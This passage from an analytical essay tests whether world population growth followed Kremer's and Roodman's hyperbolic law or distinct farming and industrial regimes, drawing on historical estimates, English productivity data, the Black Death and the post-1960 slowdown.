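| 4000–3000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 0.0037 | 19 | 1.8 |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 | 0.139 | 0.026 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| AD 1–200 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.089 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
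| 200–400 | 190 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000–1100 | 265 | 0.189 | 0.139 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1500–1600 | 425 | 0.249 | 0.223 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1600–1650 | 545 | 0 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| 1800–1850 | 900 | 0.575 | 0.472 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 2.015 | 1.582 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

From 5000 to 4000 BC, population grew about 13 times as fast as the line implies, and from 1000 to 500 BC it grew five times as fast. It did not grow between AD 200 and 400. Growth in the sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries was close to the line.

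A steep curve predicts too little growth among early farmers. Lowering the exponent makes most of the early gaps much smaller, but a gentler curve that still reaches modern growth rates predicts too much growth in Roman times. Growth in the first two centuries AD is only a quarter of what that curve implies.

### The long plateau

Between 5000 BC and 1600, world population rose about 109-fold, from 5 million to 545 million, but its growth rate did not rise steadily. The rate averaged 0.058 percent a year from 5000 to 1000 BC and 0.122 percent over the next thousand years. It then fell to 0.044 percent between AD 1 and 1000 and recovered to 0.120 percent between 1000 and 1600. By the matching levels explained earlier, population in the last of these periods was about 29 times that in the first, but the growth rate only doubled. That corresponds to a B of about 0.2. With a B of 0.55, the growth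 rate would have risen about sixfold, and with a B of 1, 29-fold.

The flattest stretch runs from 4000 to 1000 BC, when population rises sevenfold while the growth rate slips from 0.069 to 0.062 percent a year. However, the four population estimates, 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, look as if someone assumed that population roughly doubled every thousand years. If so, the plateau is a result of that assumption and isn't evidence of how population grew in the Bronze Age.

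Anyone who defends a continuous law with B near 1 has to explain both the fast start and the slow middle. Kremer suggests that the settlement of new land and biological evolution explain the fast start. He points to the Mongol conquests, the Black Death, the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty to explain the slow middle, but these all came after 1200. The slowest long period was the first millennium AD, when growth was less than half the expected rate. Kremer's main explanation for that period is the decline of the Roman Empire, but a thousand years of slow growth is hard to attribute to bad luck.

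On the regime view, all this is one farming regime in which growth averaged 0.07 percent a year. This also leaves a lot of noise to explain, since growth was twice that average from 1000 to 500 BC and three and a half times that average in the sixteenth century. Garfinkel proposed a looser version in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He thinks that if pre-modern growth was not hyperbolic, it was most likely a hard-to-characterize mess with a rough upper limit on how fast an economy could grow. Energy may have set that limit, because farming societies got nearly all of theirs from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned, and so could not easily use much more of it per person.

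Birchenall's description is closer to the arches in the previous section, where growth fades before the next era begins. Until 200 BC, population grew faster than a hyperbolic fit to the whole record implies, and then growth slowed. He estimates that population would have reached its present size around the year 1000 if the earlier trend had continued.

### Tests that stop before industry

A series of plateaus and jumps also produces a positive slope over the whole record, so several researchers have ended their data before the Industrial Revolution. Birchenall plotted growth against population from one million BC to 1400 and found no strong relationship. He also fitted the solved form of the growth law, which gives population as a function of time, to four samples.

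| Data used | Estimated B (standard error) | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.92 (0.04) | 56 |
| From 200 BC | 0.92 (0.05) | 41 |
| Up to 200 BC | 0.43 (0.10) | 15 |
| Up to 1500 | −0.03 (0.03) | 33 |

The exponent estimated from data up to 200 BC is clearly positive, and extrapolating that fit reaches infinity in 1303. Adding the next 1,700 years of data removes the effect completely, and the fit to data up to 1500 predicts a world population of less than 1 billion in 2000. The sample up to 200 BC also includes both foragers and farmers, so its positive exponent may come from the jump between the two.

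The small standard error in the last row is somewhat suspect. Birchenall fitted population levels, and these observations are far from independent because a population above the curve in one century will usually still be above it in the next. The computer's search for the best exponent also started just below B = 0, because searches from above failed to converge. However, the search for the sample up to 200 BC started from the same place and ended at 0.43, so the starting point did not determine the answer. Birchenall himself thought the early data too uncertain for any conclusion about their shape, and compared regions instead.

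Garfinkel started in 10,000 BC and refitted the power law each time he added a data point. B was not significantly above 0 until about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. His weighted result, mentioned earlier, depends so much on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC because that interval covers 5,000 of the roughly 11,700 years between 10,000 BC and 1700, and so gets 43 percent of the weight.

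He also compared the two simplest curves, exponential and strictly hyperbolic. The exponential fitted better from 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, but with the point for 10,000 BC included, both fitted about equally badly. Given his doubts about the data, he does not put much weight on any of these results.

Finding that B is not significantly above 0 also does not show that it equals 0. Garfinkel's range for B up to 1700 extends to about 0.5, which would still be hyperbolic growth and is close to Roodman's estimate. The pre-industrial data are strong evidence against strict proportionality, but they do not rule out a weaker acceleration.

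### Kremer's defense

Kremer knew that the relationship is not statistically significant in some samples. In regressions that give every interval equal weight, population becomes a significant predictor of growth by 4000 BC and remains one until the second century AD. It is significant again in 1000 and 1100, but not in the next three periods. After 1500 it is significant except for 1600 to 1650. He did not find this surprising because the observations were few and noisy, and one bad century at the end of a short sample can hide a real trend.

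Kremer also argued that ordinary significance tests are too strict here. If population growth were random and unrelated to population, a regression of growth on population would tend to give a negative slope, so a moderately positive slope is more surprising than it would appear from the usual tables. With Dickey-Fuller critical values, which are meant for this situation, population stays significant through all the disasters. He took these values from a published table for samples of 25 and noted that smaller samples would need simulations.

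His weighted regressions are even more favorable to hyperbolic growth, with a significant effect in every sample that ends after 4000 BC. But the three intervals before 10,000 BC dominate these samples and keep the fitted line near the origin, so almost any growth among later, larger populations produces a positive slope. The test mostly compares foragers with farmers, and the regime view also predicts faster growth among farmers.

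The regional results are harder to dismiss in this way, because they start in 200 BC, long after farming began. Population is significant in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, before industry had much effect on population in either place. But the errors in the full Indian regression are strongly correlated from one interval to the next, with a Durbin-Watson statistic of only 0.63, so the evidence from India is weaker than its significance level suggests.

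In his simplest argument, Kremer averages growth over long periods, so short disasters matter less. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600. He concluded that growth was already accelerating before industrialization.

### How much depends on the population of AD 1

The last two of these averages share an endpoint, the estimate of 170 million people in AD 1, so an error in that estimate raises one average and lowers the other.

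| Population in AD 1 (millions) | Growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 (% a year) | Growth, AD 1 to 1600 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 113 (Kremer's figure divided by 1.5) | 0.033 | 0.098 |
| 170 (Kremer's figure) | 0.037 | 0.073 |
| 232 (HYDE's central estimate) | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| 255 (Kremer's figure times 1.5) | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 277 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

If the true population in AD 1 was one and a half times Kremer's figure, most of the acceleration disappears. At 277 million, which is well inside HYDE's error range, there is none. An error in the other direction would make the acceleration larger, so this comparison can't show whether growth accelerated or stayed constant.

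The starting date matters too. In Kremer's figures, growth was practically the same from 5000 BC to AD 1 (0.071 percent a year) as from AD 1 to 1600 (0.073 percent). The doubling in his long averages comes entirely from the slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC, when farming was only beginning to spread.

Even if we accept his figures and dates, a doubling of the growth rate is less than the law predicts. The matching population level is about 19 times as high in the later period as in the earlier one. Strict hyperbolic growth would therefore multiply the growth rate by about 19, and a B of 0.55 would multiply it by between four and five.

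In his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano largely accepted the criticism of the AD 1 estimate and agreed that removing the uncertain data eliminates one piece of evidence for acceleration. But those data also show slow growth after AD 1, which was among the main evidence against acceleration. Discarding them should therefore make people less certain, but it shouldn't make them believe in growth regimes.

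This point is fair and applies to most of the plateau. A flat stretch based on unreliable estimates is not strong evidence for a growth regime. Without it, the choice between the theories depends on the jumps at either end and on how likely each theory seemed beforehand. Christiano gives a higher prior probability to a quantity that rises continuously but erratically than to one that changes in two discontinuous steps. He suspects that people take the steps seriously mainly because of a popular idea that farming and industry were separate revolutions.

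Garfinkel replied that economic historians base their accounts of these revolutions on much more than estimates of world output, although he conceded that their evidence is also far from great. He doubts that the sources of growth were the same throughout. In China between AD 200 and 1800, for instance, much of the growth seems to have come from new crops, such as early-ripening rice and, later, plants from the Americas, and from turning marshes and hillsides into farmland. Better machines and methods apparently mattered less.

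### The farming jump

In Kremer's table, growth rises from 0.0045 percent a year between 10,000 and 5000 BC to 0.069 percent between 4000 and 3000 BC, about a 15-fold increase. Population at the start of the interval rises only from 4 to 7 million. For the population level alone to explain the faster growth, B would have to be about 4.9, or 3.5 with matching levels. No estimate from the full record is close to either value.

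HYDE's much higher figure for 5000 BC removes most of this jump, but it may only move it several thousand years earlier, to the start of farming. HYDE's growth rate of 0.03 percent a year from 10,000 to 5000 BC is ten times the rate that Deevey's figures give for the 15,000 years before that. Given the doubts about Deevey's figures, the size of this earlier jump is very uncertain.

Radiocarbon dating lets researchers study this period without relying on the same chain of population estimates. Archaeologists count dated remains, such as bones and charcoal, from different periods in one region, and correct for the decay of older material. More remains from a period suggest more people. Garfinkel looked at the graphs and summary statistics from a number of these studies. Most of the graphs show a large, concentrated burst of growth, often followed by a flat or declining population. The researchers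 often attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming in the region.

Average growth over the few thousand years around a burst is similar to the usual growth estimates for AD 1 to 1500. If that is right, there may have been little acceleration during the farming era. Roodman called this the best part of Garfinkel's paper because it suggests farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions, much as industry did later.

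We can't infer the shape of growth within regions from the shape of the world series. Suppose that five regions start with equal populations, and each grows fivefold during a different millennium and stays constant otherwise. Every region grows by 0.16 percent a year during its own burst. World growth, however, starts at 0.059 percent a year in the first millennium and falls to 0.017 percent by the fifth, because each burst adds the same number of people to a larger total. On the plot, this appears as an early jump followed by a gradual decline, even though the regional bursts were identical.

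Christiano has several objections to the radiocarbon evidence. The method is least trustworthy when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind, as they do when foragers become farmers. A settled village might leave more datable material per person than a moving band, so its appearance would look like population growth. He also notes that the supposed turning point is a different event in each region. In most cases farming had begun earlier, and he suspects that researchers placed the start of "intensive" farming wherever the curve began to rise.

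His other objection is statistical. He had fitted curves to simulated histories from models in which growth accelerates continuously but with random shocks, and individual histories often looked like the radiocarbon graphs. Joining two unrelated curves at a convenient date gave a good fit even though the simulated process had no break. Garfinkel admitted he wasn't sure whether the definition of intensive farming was circular, and he gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost completely uninformative about this question.

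The bursts are reasonable evidence that early growth was uneven. They would be much better evidence for regimes if researchers had dated the start of intensive farming from seeds, tools or field systems before looking at the population curve.

### The industrial jump

The data improve after 1500, and growth no longer looks flat. In Kremer's table, population grows by 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century, 0.33 percent in the early eighteenth, 0.58 percent in the early nineteenth, 0.92 percent in the 1920s and 2.02 percent in the 1960s. There are setbacks, but no long period at a constant rate. From the first of these intervals to the last, the population at the start of the interval rises about sevenfold and the growth rate about eightfold, which corresponds to a B of about 1.1. Kremer's rough proportionality between growth and population therefore describes these centuries well, whether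 or not it holds for earlier ones.

This is why Christiano complains that three constant growth rates fit the recent data terribly. Garfinkel answers that the transition between two regimes need not be quick or follow a simple curve, especially in a world total, since new methods spread unevenly. He also warns against reading much into the exact shape, because even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. His answer is reasonable, but a regime theory that allows a transition to take any shape and last several centuries predicts very little about this part of the plot.

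Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives more detail on the stricter version of his percentile check, which predicts each date using only earlier data. He fitted his model to world output up to 1700, simulated many possible paths from 1700 to 1820, and compared them with the estimate for 1820, $741 billion in 1990 dollars. The estimate was at the 95th percentile, so only about 5 percent of the simulated paths were higher. (Doubling the 5 percent to count equally extreme low outcomes gives the probability of about 0.1 mentioned earlier.)

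That result alone is weak evidence, but Roodman then added the 1820 figure to the data and predicted 1870, then added the 1870 figure and predicted 1913. Actual output was above the 90th percentile both times, even though the data now included the earlier acceleration. If the model were correct, output would have a one-in-ten chance of landing that high at each date, regardless of earlier results, so the chance of three in a row would be one in a thousand. Across all 14 dates he tested, the chance of finding such a run is still only about 1 percent.

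Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This is probably the best statistical evidence for a jump, partly because it comes from someone who set out to model growth as continuous. But it depends on his assumption that shocks are independent. As one commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* pointed out, a period of stagnation or rapid growth is more likely to be followed by another of the same kind. If good luck tends to persist for a century or two, three high results in a row are less remarkable. The method also cannot test the farming jump, because there are too few observations before about 1500 to fit the model reliably.

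Kremer's evidence for a break in 1800 is weaker and depends on where the data end. He used a Chow test, which fits separate lines before and after a chosen date and checks whether they fit better than a single line by more than chance would explain. The test does not find a break in 1800 with the full sample, but it can if the sample stops in 1960. The slower growth of the last decades seems to hide the break. From the 1800–1850 point to the 1960s point, growth rises by 0.68 percentage points per billion people, well above the 0.52 of his main regression. Including the 1970s and 1980s makes the later line less steep.

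Kremer thought a break was plausible because changes in society might have made each researcher more productive, or one group of inventions might have made the next easier to find. In his model, either change makes the line steeper, so growth still depends on population, but the same number of people produces faster growth. This combines the two views, with a regime shift that changes the slope instead of moving growth from one flat step to another.

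Industry may not have caused the whole jump. In Kremer's table, world population grew by almost half between 1700 and 1800, from 610 to 900 million. Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little to growth before the nineteenth century, and that historians consider the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas a major cause of the earlier population surge. Part of the unexpectedly high output in 1820 may therefore come from a one-time exchange of crops. But better ships arguably made that exchange possible, which would make it part of the normal process of technological growth.

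Garfinkel lists many other differences between farming and industrial economies, including literacy, transport, financial and legal institutions, and organized research. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden jump harder to explain, because all the items would have to change at about the same time. If they changed at different times, together they would accelerate growth gradually. Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries and partly caused one another, but he concedes that no historian's account of these links is fully satisfying.

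### When English productivity began to grow

England has much better early records than the world as a whole, so they can help date the jump. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Productivity here means how much the economy produces from given amounts of land, labor and capital, which is close to what Kremer calls technology.

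One method infers productivity from wages and population. With a fixed amount of land and unchanged technology, more workers means lower wages, so if wages are higher than before at the same population, productivity must have risen. The fall in population after the Black Death provides an estimate of how strongly population affects wages, and a full model of wages and population growth gives similar results. Around 1630, England had almost the same population and real wage as in 1300, which suggests that productivity had hardly changed in three centuries. After that, wages began to rise above the level the old relationship would give.

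| Period | Productivity growth per decade |
|---|---|
| 1250–1590 | 0% |
| 1600–1800 | about 2% |
| 1810–1860 | about 5% |

These results fit the regime view better than a smooth law. Productivity growth was zero for more than three centuries, then started about two hundred years before 1800, well before the factories. A single step around 1800 therefore does not fit either. The pattern is closer to a long transition with at least two stages.

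The estimates do not rule out slow growth before 1600. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the productivity growth implied by Kremer's population data for 1200 to 1500 is within their margin of uncertainty. World population grew by about 0.055 percent a year over that period, and in Kremer's model technology grows about a third as fast as population if land's share of output is one-third. By this rough calculation, productivity grew by less than 0.2 percent per decade, which would be very hard to distinguish from zero. Kremer's theory also applies to everyone who shares ideas, not to a single country, so a late start in England could reflect slow adoption of ideas that already existed elsewhere.

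Bouscasse and colleagues also found that much of the rise in output growth during the Industrial Revolution came from land becoming less important, and that faster invention was not the main reason. Coal and steam power supplied energy that had previously required fields and forests, so the economy could add more workers and machines before running short of land. The researchers inferred this change from land rents, which rose only modestly after 1760 while labor and capital grew very fast. If they assume instead that land's importance stayed the same, they estimate a much larger break in productivity in 1810.

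In Kremer's equation, population growth equals the growth of technology divided by land's share of output. If land's share falls from a third to a sixth, the same rate of invention supports population growth twice as fast. The points on the plot would then jump even though people were not producing ideas any faster. The equation also assumes that population adjusts immediately, but in England it adjusted slowly. Doubling real incomes there raised population growth by an estimated 3 to 6 percentage points or so per decade. A sudden change in technology or in the need for land would therefore appear in the population data as a gradual rise over several generations, so the world plot is a poor guide to how sudden the original change was.

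## Reading reversals after plagues and collapses

A plague helps separate the effect of population from that of time, because population drops to a level it had passed generations earlier while time moves forward. The accounts of growth give different predictions for what happens next.

Suppose a plague kills 30 percent of a population that has been growing by 0.1 percent a year. If growth depends only on the population level, the loss multiplies the growth rate by 0.7^B, so the rate falls to 0.07 percent when B is 1 and to about 0.082 percent when B is 0.55. In a fixed regime, the rate stays at 0.1 percent. Under Malthusian adjustment, it rises for a time because each survivor has more land and earns more. Higher incomes let people marry earlier, raise more children and live longer.

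| Account | Growth just after the plague (% a year) | Years to regain the old population |
|---|---|---|
| Level only, B = 1 | 0.070 | 429 |
| Level only, B = 0.55 | 0.082 | 394 |
| Fixed regime | 0.100 | 357 |
| Malthusian adjustment | above 0.100, then falling | fewer than 357 |

On the plot, all these paths begin with a point below the horizontal axis, because growth is negative during the plague, and the next point lies further left. If growth depends only on the level, that next point lies on the curve the population climbed before, and the population climbs it again. In a fixed regime, the point returns to its old height and moves right along the same flat step. Under Malthusian adjustment, it lands above the old path and drifts down toward it as the population recovers, so the full path forms a clockwise loop.

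If the growth rate depends only on the level, the damage is also permanent. The population has to repeat the last 429 years of its growth (394 if B is 0.55), and it reaches every higher level that much later. Roodman gives the example of an epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

### Three episodes in the world series

Kremer's world series contains no loss close to 30 percent. Population falls only once, from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400. It then grows by 0.194 percent a year over the next century, compared with about 0.18 percent on his regression line.

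This match barely tests the line. When B is 1, a 3 percent fall in population lowers the growth rate by 3 percent, or about 0.005 percentage points. After a century, the difference is roughly 2 million people in a total of 425 million, and nobody knows the population of 1500 that accurately. The match also depends on the choice of curve. The gentler curve from the previous section, with a B of 0.56, gives 0.34 percent for the fifteenth century, well above the actual figure.

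The fall is small partly because the interval is long. It includes several decades of growth before the plague, any recovery after it, and growth in places the plague missed. If Europe held a fifth of the world's people and a third of Europeans died, those deaths alone would cut the world total by nearly 7 percent.

In the other two episodes, the world total doesn't fall. It is 360 million in both 1200 and 1300, a century that includes the Mongol conquests, and 545 million in both 1600 and 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell. Because each period starts and ends at the same level, a law based on the level predicts no change in growth afterward. Growth from 1650 to 1700 was 0.225 percent a year, slightly less than the 0.249 percent of the sixteenth century, so the world series shows no rebound. But the difference amounts to only about 7 million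 people by 1700, again too small to mean much.

Kremer also puts China's population at 115 million in 1200, 86 million in 1300, 160 million in 1600 and 140 million in 1650. Subtracting these figures from his world totals lets us calculate growth rates for the rest of the world.

| Period | China (% a year) | Rest of the world (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1200–1300 | −0.29 | 0.11 |
| 1300–1600 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
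| 1600–1650 | −0.27 | 0.10 |

Outside China, population grew at almost the same rate in all three periods. The two zeros on the world plot therefore come from large losses in one country, which happened to cancel out growth elsewhere. (The steady rate for the rest of the world hides the Black Death, which falls within the second period.)

Kremer calls the Black Death and the Mongol conquests "negative outliers," and he treats the disasters of 1600 to 1650 the same way. He means that these points lie far below the line for reasons outside his model. If wars and plagues occur at random and leave the link between population and invention intact, growth should return to the line afterward, and it roughly does.

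Treating one or two points as outliers is reasonable, but it is less convincing here because three of the five intervals between 1200 and 1650 are outliers. Average growth over the whole period was 0.092 percent a year, less than half of what the line gives. A line that fits only the good centuries overstates how fast population grows in the long run. A larger and better connected world might also have worse epidemics as well as more inventions, because trade routes spread diseases along with useful ideas. The Black Death reached Sicily in October 1347 on merchant ships from the Crimea, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of the Black Death* (2022).

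### Europe after 1348

Individual regions lost enough people for the predictions to differ noticeably. Kremer says the Black Death reduced Europe's population by a third. *Pandemics and cities*, a study in the *Journal of Urban Economics*, puts the deaths between 1347 and 1352 at 40 percent. A review by Remi Jedwab, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama, quoted in Conversable Economist, gives 30 to 50 percent for Europe and the Middle East together. For England, one estimate is as high as 62.5 percent.

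Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in an earlier version of their review *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, report that the plague was highly disruptive at first, but that survivors' wages and income per person rose. In England, a law of 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level. It may have held them down for a few years, but they had risen strongly by the 1360s. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s and find that each 1 percent fall in population raised real wages by about 0.7 percent. At that rate, halving the population would raise real wages by about 62 percent.

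Higher wages did not bring a quick recovery, though. Plague kept returning, and in 1450 England had only half as many people as in 1300. Population did not return to its 1300 level until about 1630. It fell for a century while workers were unusually well off, which seems to contradict Malthusian adjustment. Each new outbreak probably killed more people than better living standards added.

Once the population started growing, it doubled in about 180 years, an average growth rate of 0.39 percent a year. This roughly agrees with the estimate, mentioned earlier, that a doubling of real incomes in England raised population growth by 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. A 62 percent wage increase is about 0.7 of a doubling, so it should add between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points a year. The actual rate is near the top of this range, even though the boost should have faded as wages fell. The estimate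 comes from the same wage and population records, so this comparison isn't an independent check.

Cities also recovered slowly. VoxEU's *How Black Death changed Europe's cities* uses data on plague deaths in 165 cities, which held 60 percent of western Europe's urban population. For every 10 percentage points of additional mortality, a city's population fell by a further 8.7 percentage points between 1300 and 1400. The worst-hit cities had therefore made up little of the difference about half a century after the plague. *Pandemics and cities* finds that cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries on average, but that some did much better than others. A city that had lost 40 percent of its people would have to grow by about 0.26 percent a year to recover in two centuries. But cities can attract people from the countryside, so their growth is a poor guide to how fast a whole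 population replaces its dead.

### Why a region is not a clean test

Europe's smaller population eventually grew quite fast after 1348, but this is weak evidence against hyperbolic growth because Kremer's theory covers everyone who shares ideas, however slowly. Europeans could still adopt inventions from China or the Middle East, so the number of people who might invent something useful to them had fallen by much less than the number of Europeans.

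Farmers in one region can use ideas from another, but not its empty fields. A plague in Europe leaves more land for each European and does little for anyone in China. Regional losses are therefore a fairly good test of Malthusian adjustment, but a poor test of whether more people produce faster technological progress.

China's recovery from its thirteenth-century population loss is consistent with Malthusian adjustment. China lost a quarter of its people in that century, and its population then grew almost twice as fast as the rest of the world's over the next three hundred years. But that comparison relies on two estimates from an atlas whose figures for this period are doubtful. New crops also helped China's population grow.

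The population collapse in the Americas after 1492 doesn't clearly show whether losing people slows invention, because the ships that brought deadly diseases also ended more than ten thousand years of isolation. Contact also brought conquest, forced labor, livestock and iron tools, so any change in growth could come from the loss of people, the new technology or colonial rule. If the population had collapsed while the Americas remained isolated, we could see whether invention slowed.

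The size of the loss is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many people lived there beforehand. McEvedy and Jones estimate 14 million in 1500, which Kremer describes as near the low end of a wide range. If the true figure was 50 million and the world total for 1600 is correct, the world had 461 million people in 1500 instead of 425 million, and growth in the sixteenth century falls from 0.249 to 0.167 percent a year. In that case, the century's growth was fairly ordinary, and it looks rapid on the world plot only because the estimate for 1500 missed people who later died.

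### Losing people but keeping knowledge

Even in a completely isolated region, a rebound would not refute Kremer's theory. A plague kills people, but most of what they knew, such as how to rotate crops or build a watermill, survives in books, tools and the survivors' habits. A model therefore has to track technology and population separately to predict what happens next.

In Kremer's fuller model, technology still grows at a rate proportional to population, but population takes time to adjust to technology. Population grows faster when income per person is higher, at least while people are poor. If land's share of output is one-third, losing 30 percent of the population but no technology raises income per person by about 13 percent.

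With 30 percent fewer potential inventors after the plague, technology improves at only 70 percent of its former rate, but higher income makes population grow faster. The income effect is larger at first because technology was already improving very slowly. Once population catches up with existing technology, income falls back and growth again depends on how fast people invent things. In the long run, growth is still faster than exponential.

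How fast income returns to its long-run level depends on how strongly births and deaths respond to income. Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, calculates the speed for England using typical estimates from earlier research. A 1 percent rise in income increases the number of surviving children by about 0.21 percent, through marriage and fertility, and adult survival by 0.1 percent. The sum of these responses, multiplied by land's share, which he sets at one-half, is 0.155. Income therefore loses about 15 percent of its excess over the long-run level in each generation, which gives the shock a half-life of about 4.5 generations, or 112 years.

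Other estimates of the half-life range widely. Bouscasse and colleagues also find a half-life of more than 100 years for preindustrial England. The published version of Deseau's paper, *Speed of convergence in a Malthusian world* (2024), finds half-lives in nine European economies ranging from 20 years in Sweden to about 230 in England. Another study found half-lives between 11 and 29 years for a panel of 17 countries, but Deseau points out that it used interpolated data.

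The next table applies three of these half-lives to the plague at the start of this section, assuming that income had been steady beforehand.

| Half-life (years) | Growth just after the plague (% a year) | Years to regain the old population |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.34 | about 55 |
| 112 | 0.32 | about 150 |
| 230 | 0.21 | about 200 |

Even with the slowest adjustment, growth doubles after the plague, whereas under the one-variable law with B = 1 it falls by 30 percent. With a half-life of 112 years, growth is still about 0.18 percent when the population regains its old level, because technology has improved in the meantime. The lasting delay is only about 50 years, compared with 429 under the one-variable law, and comes from the loss of inventions that the missing people would have made.

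A rebound is therefore strong evidence against the one-variable equation as a description of growth after a plague, but not against the idea that more people produce more inventions. The equation works only while population is a good measure of technology. After a plague it isn't, so an analyst who still uses the equation will treat the loss of people as a loss of knowledge. Even Kremer's simple model doesn't really predict slow growth after a plague, because it assumes that population adjusts instantly, which means the survivors would replace the dead at once.

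Kremer noted that if population adjusts slowly, the link between population and technological change could be weak or even negative over short periods, because temporary changes in income might affect research. The survivors of a plague, for example, would be richer and might each invent more. However, with land's share of output at one-third, total invention would speed up after a plague only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. That seems unlikely, so plagues probably slowed invention somewhat.

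The missing Malthusian adjustment is a bigger problem for Roodman, whose equation for output has only one variable. He acknowledges that this probably makes his model too unstable. In the version he fitted to data going back to one million BC, 98 of 99 simulated histories never escape decline. A run of bad luck lowers output, which lowers growth, and nothing in the model makes the survivors better off. He defends the simplification partly by arguing that the variables in a system all accelerate together as it approaches a singularity, so one equation can approximate them, but this argument is more persuasive for the nineteenth century than for the fourteenth.

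A rebound also doesn't favor the regime view over Kremer's fuller model, because both predict one. Even if technology improved at a constant rate throughout the farming era, survivors of a plague would have more land, and population would grow faster for a while. The two views differ on the rate of invention, which should slow after the plague in Kremer's model and stay the same in a fixed regime. English productivity growth before 1600 was too close to zero to show whether it slowed. If it was a few tenths of a percent per decade, a 30 percent slowdown would lower it by about a tenth of a percentage point per decade, which is far too small to detect in wage records.

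### When knowledge is lost too

Some collapses destroy knowledge as well as people. The land can then no longer support as many people as before, and there may be no rebound. The loss of knowledge doesn't have to be large. With land's share at one-third, an 11 percent fall in technology cancels the entire income gain from losing 30 percent of the population. The region is left with fewer people and fewer inventors, at the old income. On the plot, its point moves back down the curve, as the one-variable law predicts.

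Wages are therefore a useful way to distinguish the two kinds of collapse. If they rise, people died but most of their knowledge survived. If they stay the same or fall while population drops, something that made people productive has probably gone too. By this standard, the Black Death was mainly a loss of people. (Wages can't settle everything, since Jedwab and colleagues find that the gains lasted only in some parts of Europe, which suggests that the plague also changed other things there.)

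The clearest example of lost knowledge comes from Tasmania's very small population. Archaeological evidence shows that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability, although they probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago. Kremer suggests allowing for such cases by adding a constant loss of technology to his model. Growth then accelerates as usual if the population is large enough to invent things faster than it forgets them. A smaller population forgets faster than it invents, which shrinks it further and can end in extinction. He thinks this matters for places like Flinders Island but not much for the world as a whole.

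Roodman's fit from one million BC is consistent with this. He estimates steady decay at about 0.004 percent a year, which would halve the world's productive capacity in around 17,500 years. He thinks a rate this slow is implausible for buildings or skills but could make sense if ideas are what matter in the long run. The estimate is an average over a million years, though, so it can't rule out large losses in particular centuries.

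The late Roman period may be a larger example. McEvedy and Jones estimate that world population stayed at 190 million from AD 200 to 400, which produces part of the plateau discussed earlier. *Historical Estimates of World Population*, a table copied from the U.S. Census Bureau, lists estimates by the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben that fall from 256 to 206 million over the same two centuries and stay there until 500. If Biraben is right, the world lost a fifth of its people and had not started to recover a century later. A loss of administration, trade and technical skill could explain this, as could repeated epidemics like those in England after 1348, but there is no good way to tell which without wage data for the whole world.

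### Declines that are missing from the data

The gap between those two series points to a wider problem. The Black Death is the only fall in world population in McEvedy and Jones, which Birchenall calls an important inconsistency because genetic and archaeological evidence suggests that population fluctuated a lot. Their preference for smooth curves may be part of the reason. Wide spacing between estimates also hides falls. A region with a 20-year half-life would recover from a 30 percent loss in about 55 years, so two estimates a century apart could miss the plague completely.

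A data series that omits declines makes growth look steadier than it was and hides rebounds. If population fell sharply in one century and recovered in the next, a smooth series puts both points near the line, when the first should be far below it and the second well above it.

Output data are even less suitable for studying reversals. In Kremer's production function, with land's share at one-third, a 30 percent fall in population lowers output by only about 21 percent, because each survivor produces more. Roodman's series has the further problem that income per person falls along with population over the century of the Black Death, from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400. World output therefore falls by about 4.5 percent while population falls by less than 3 percent, so the series shows no sign of Malthusian adjustment after the plague.

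## Reading the slowdown since 1960 and extending the line

The period since 1960 is the best-measured part of the plot. Von Foerster and his colleagues used estimates up to 1958, and Kremer's data end in 1990, so later data can test both fits.

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports current United Nations projections of 8.23 billion people in 2025 and 8.30 billion in July 2026, with annual growth of 0.83 percent. At 8.2 billion people, Kremer's line gives 4.3 percent, about five times the projected rate.

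The table uses Kremer's figures up to 1990, Roodman's from 1990 to 2019, and the UN's for the last row. The final column assumes B = 1 and a singularity in mid-November 2026.

| Period | Starting population (billions) | Observed growth (% a year) | Kremer's line (% a year) | Von Foerster's curve (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 3.02 | 2.02 | 1.58 | 1.6 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.69 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 1.9 |
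| 1980–1990 | 4.45 | 1.81 | 2.33 | 2.4 |
| 1990–2000 | 5.27 | 1.43 | 2.76 | 3.2 |
| 2000–2010 | 6.08 | 1.23 | 3.18 | 4.7 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.87 | 1.15 | 3.60 | 8.5 |
| 2025–2026 | 8.23 | 0.83 | 4.31 | over 100 |

The largest error in Kremer's sample, in the 1980s, was about half a percentage point. The error for the 1990s was 1.3 points, and it is now about 3.5.

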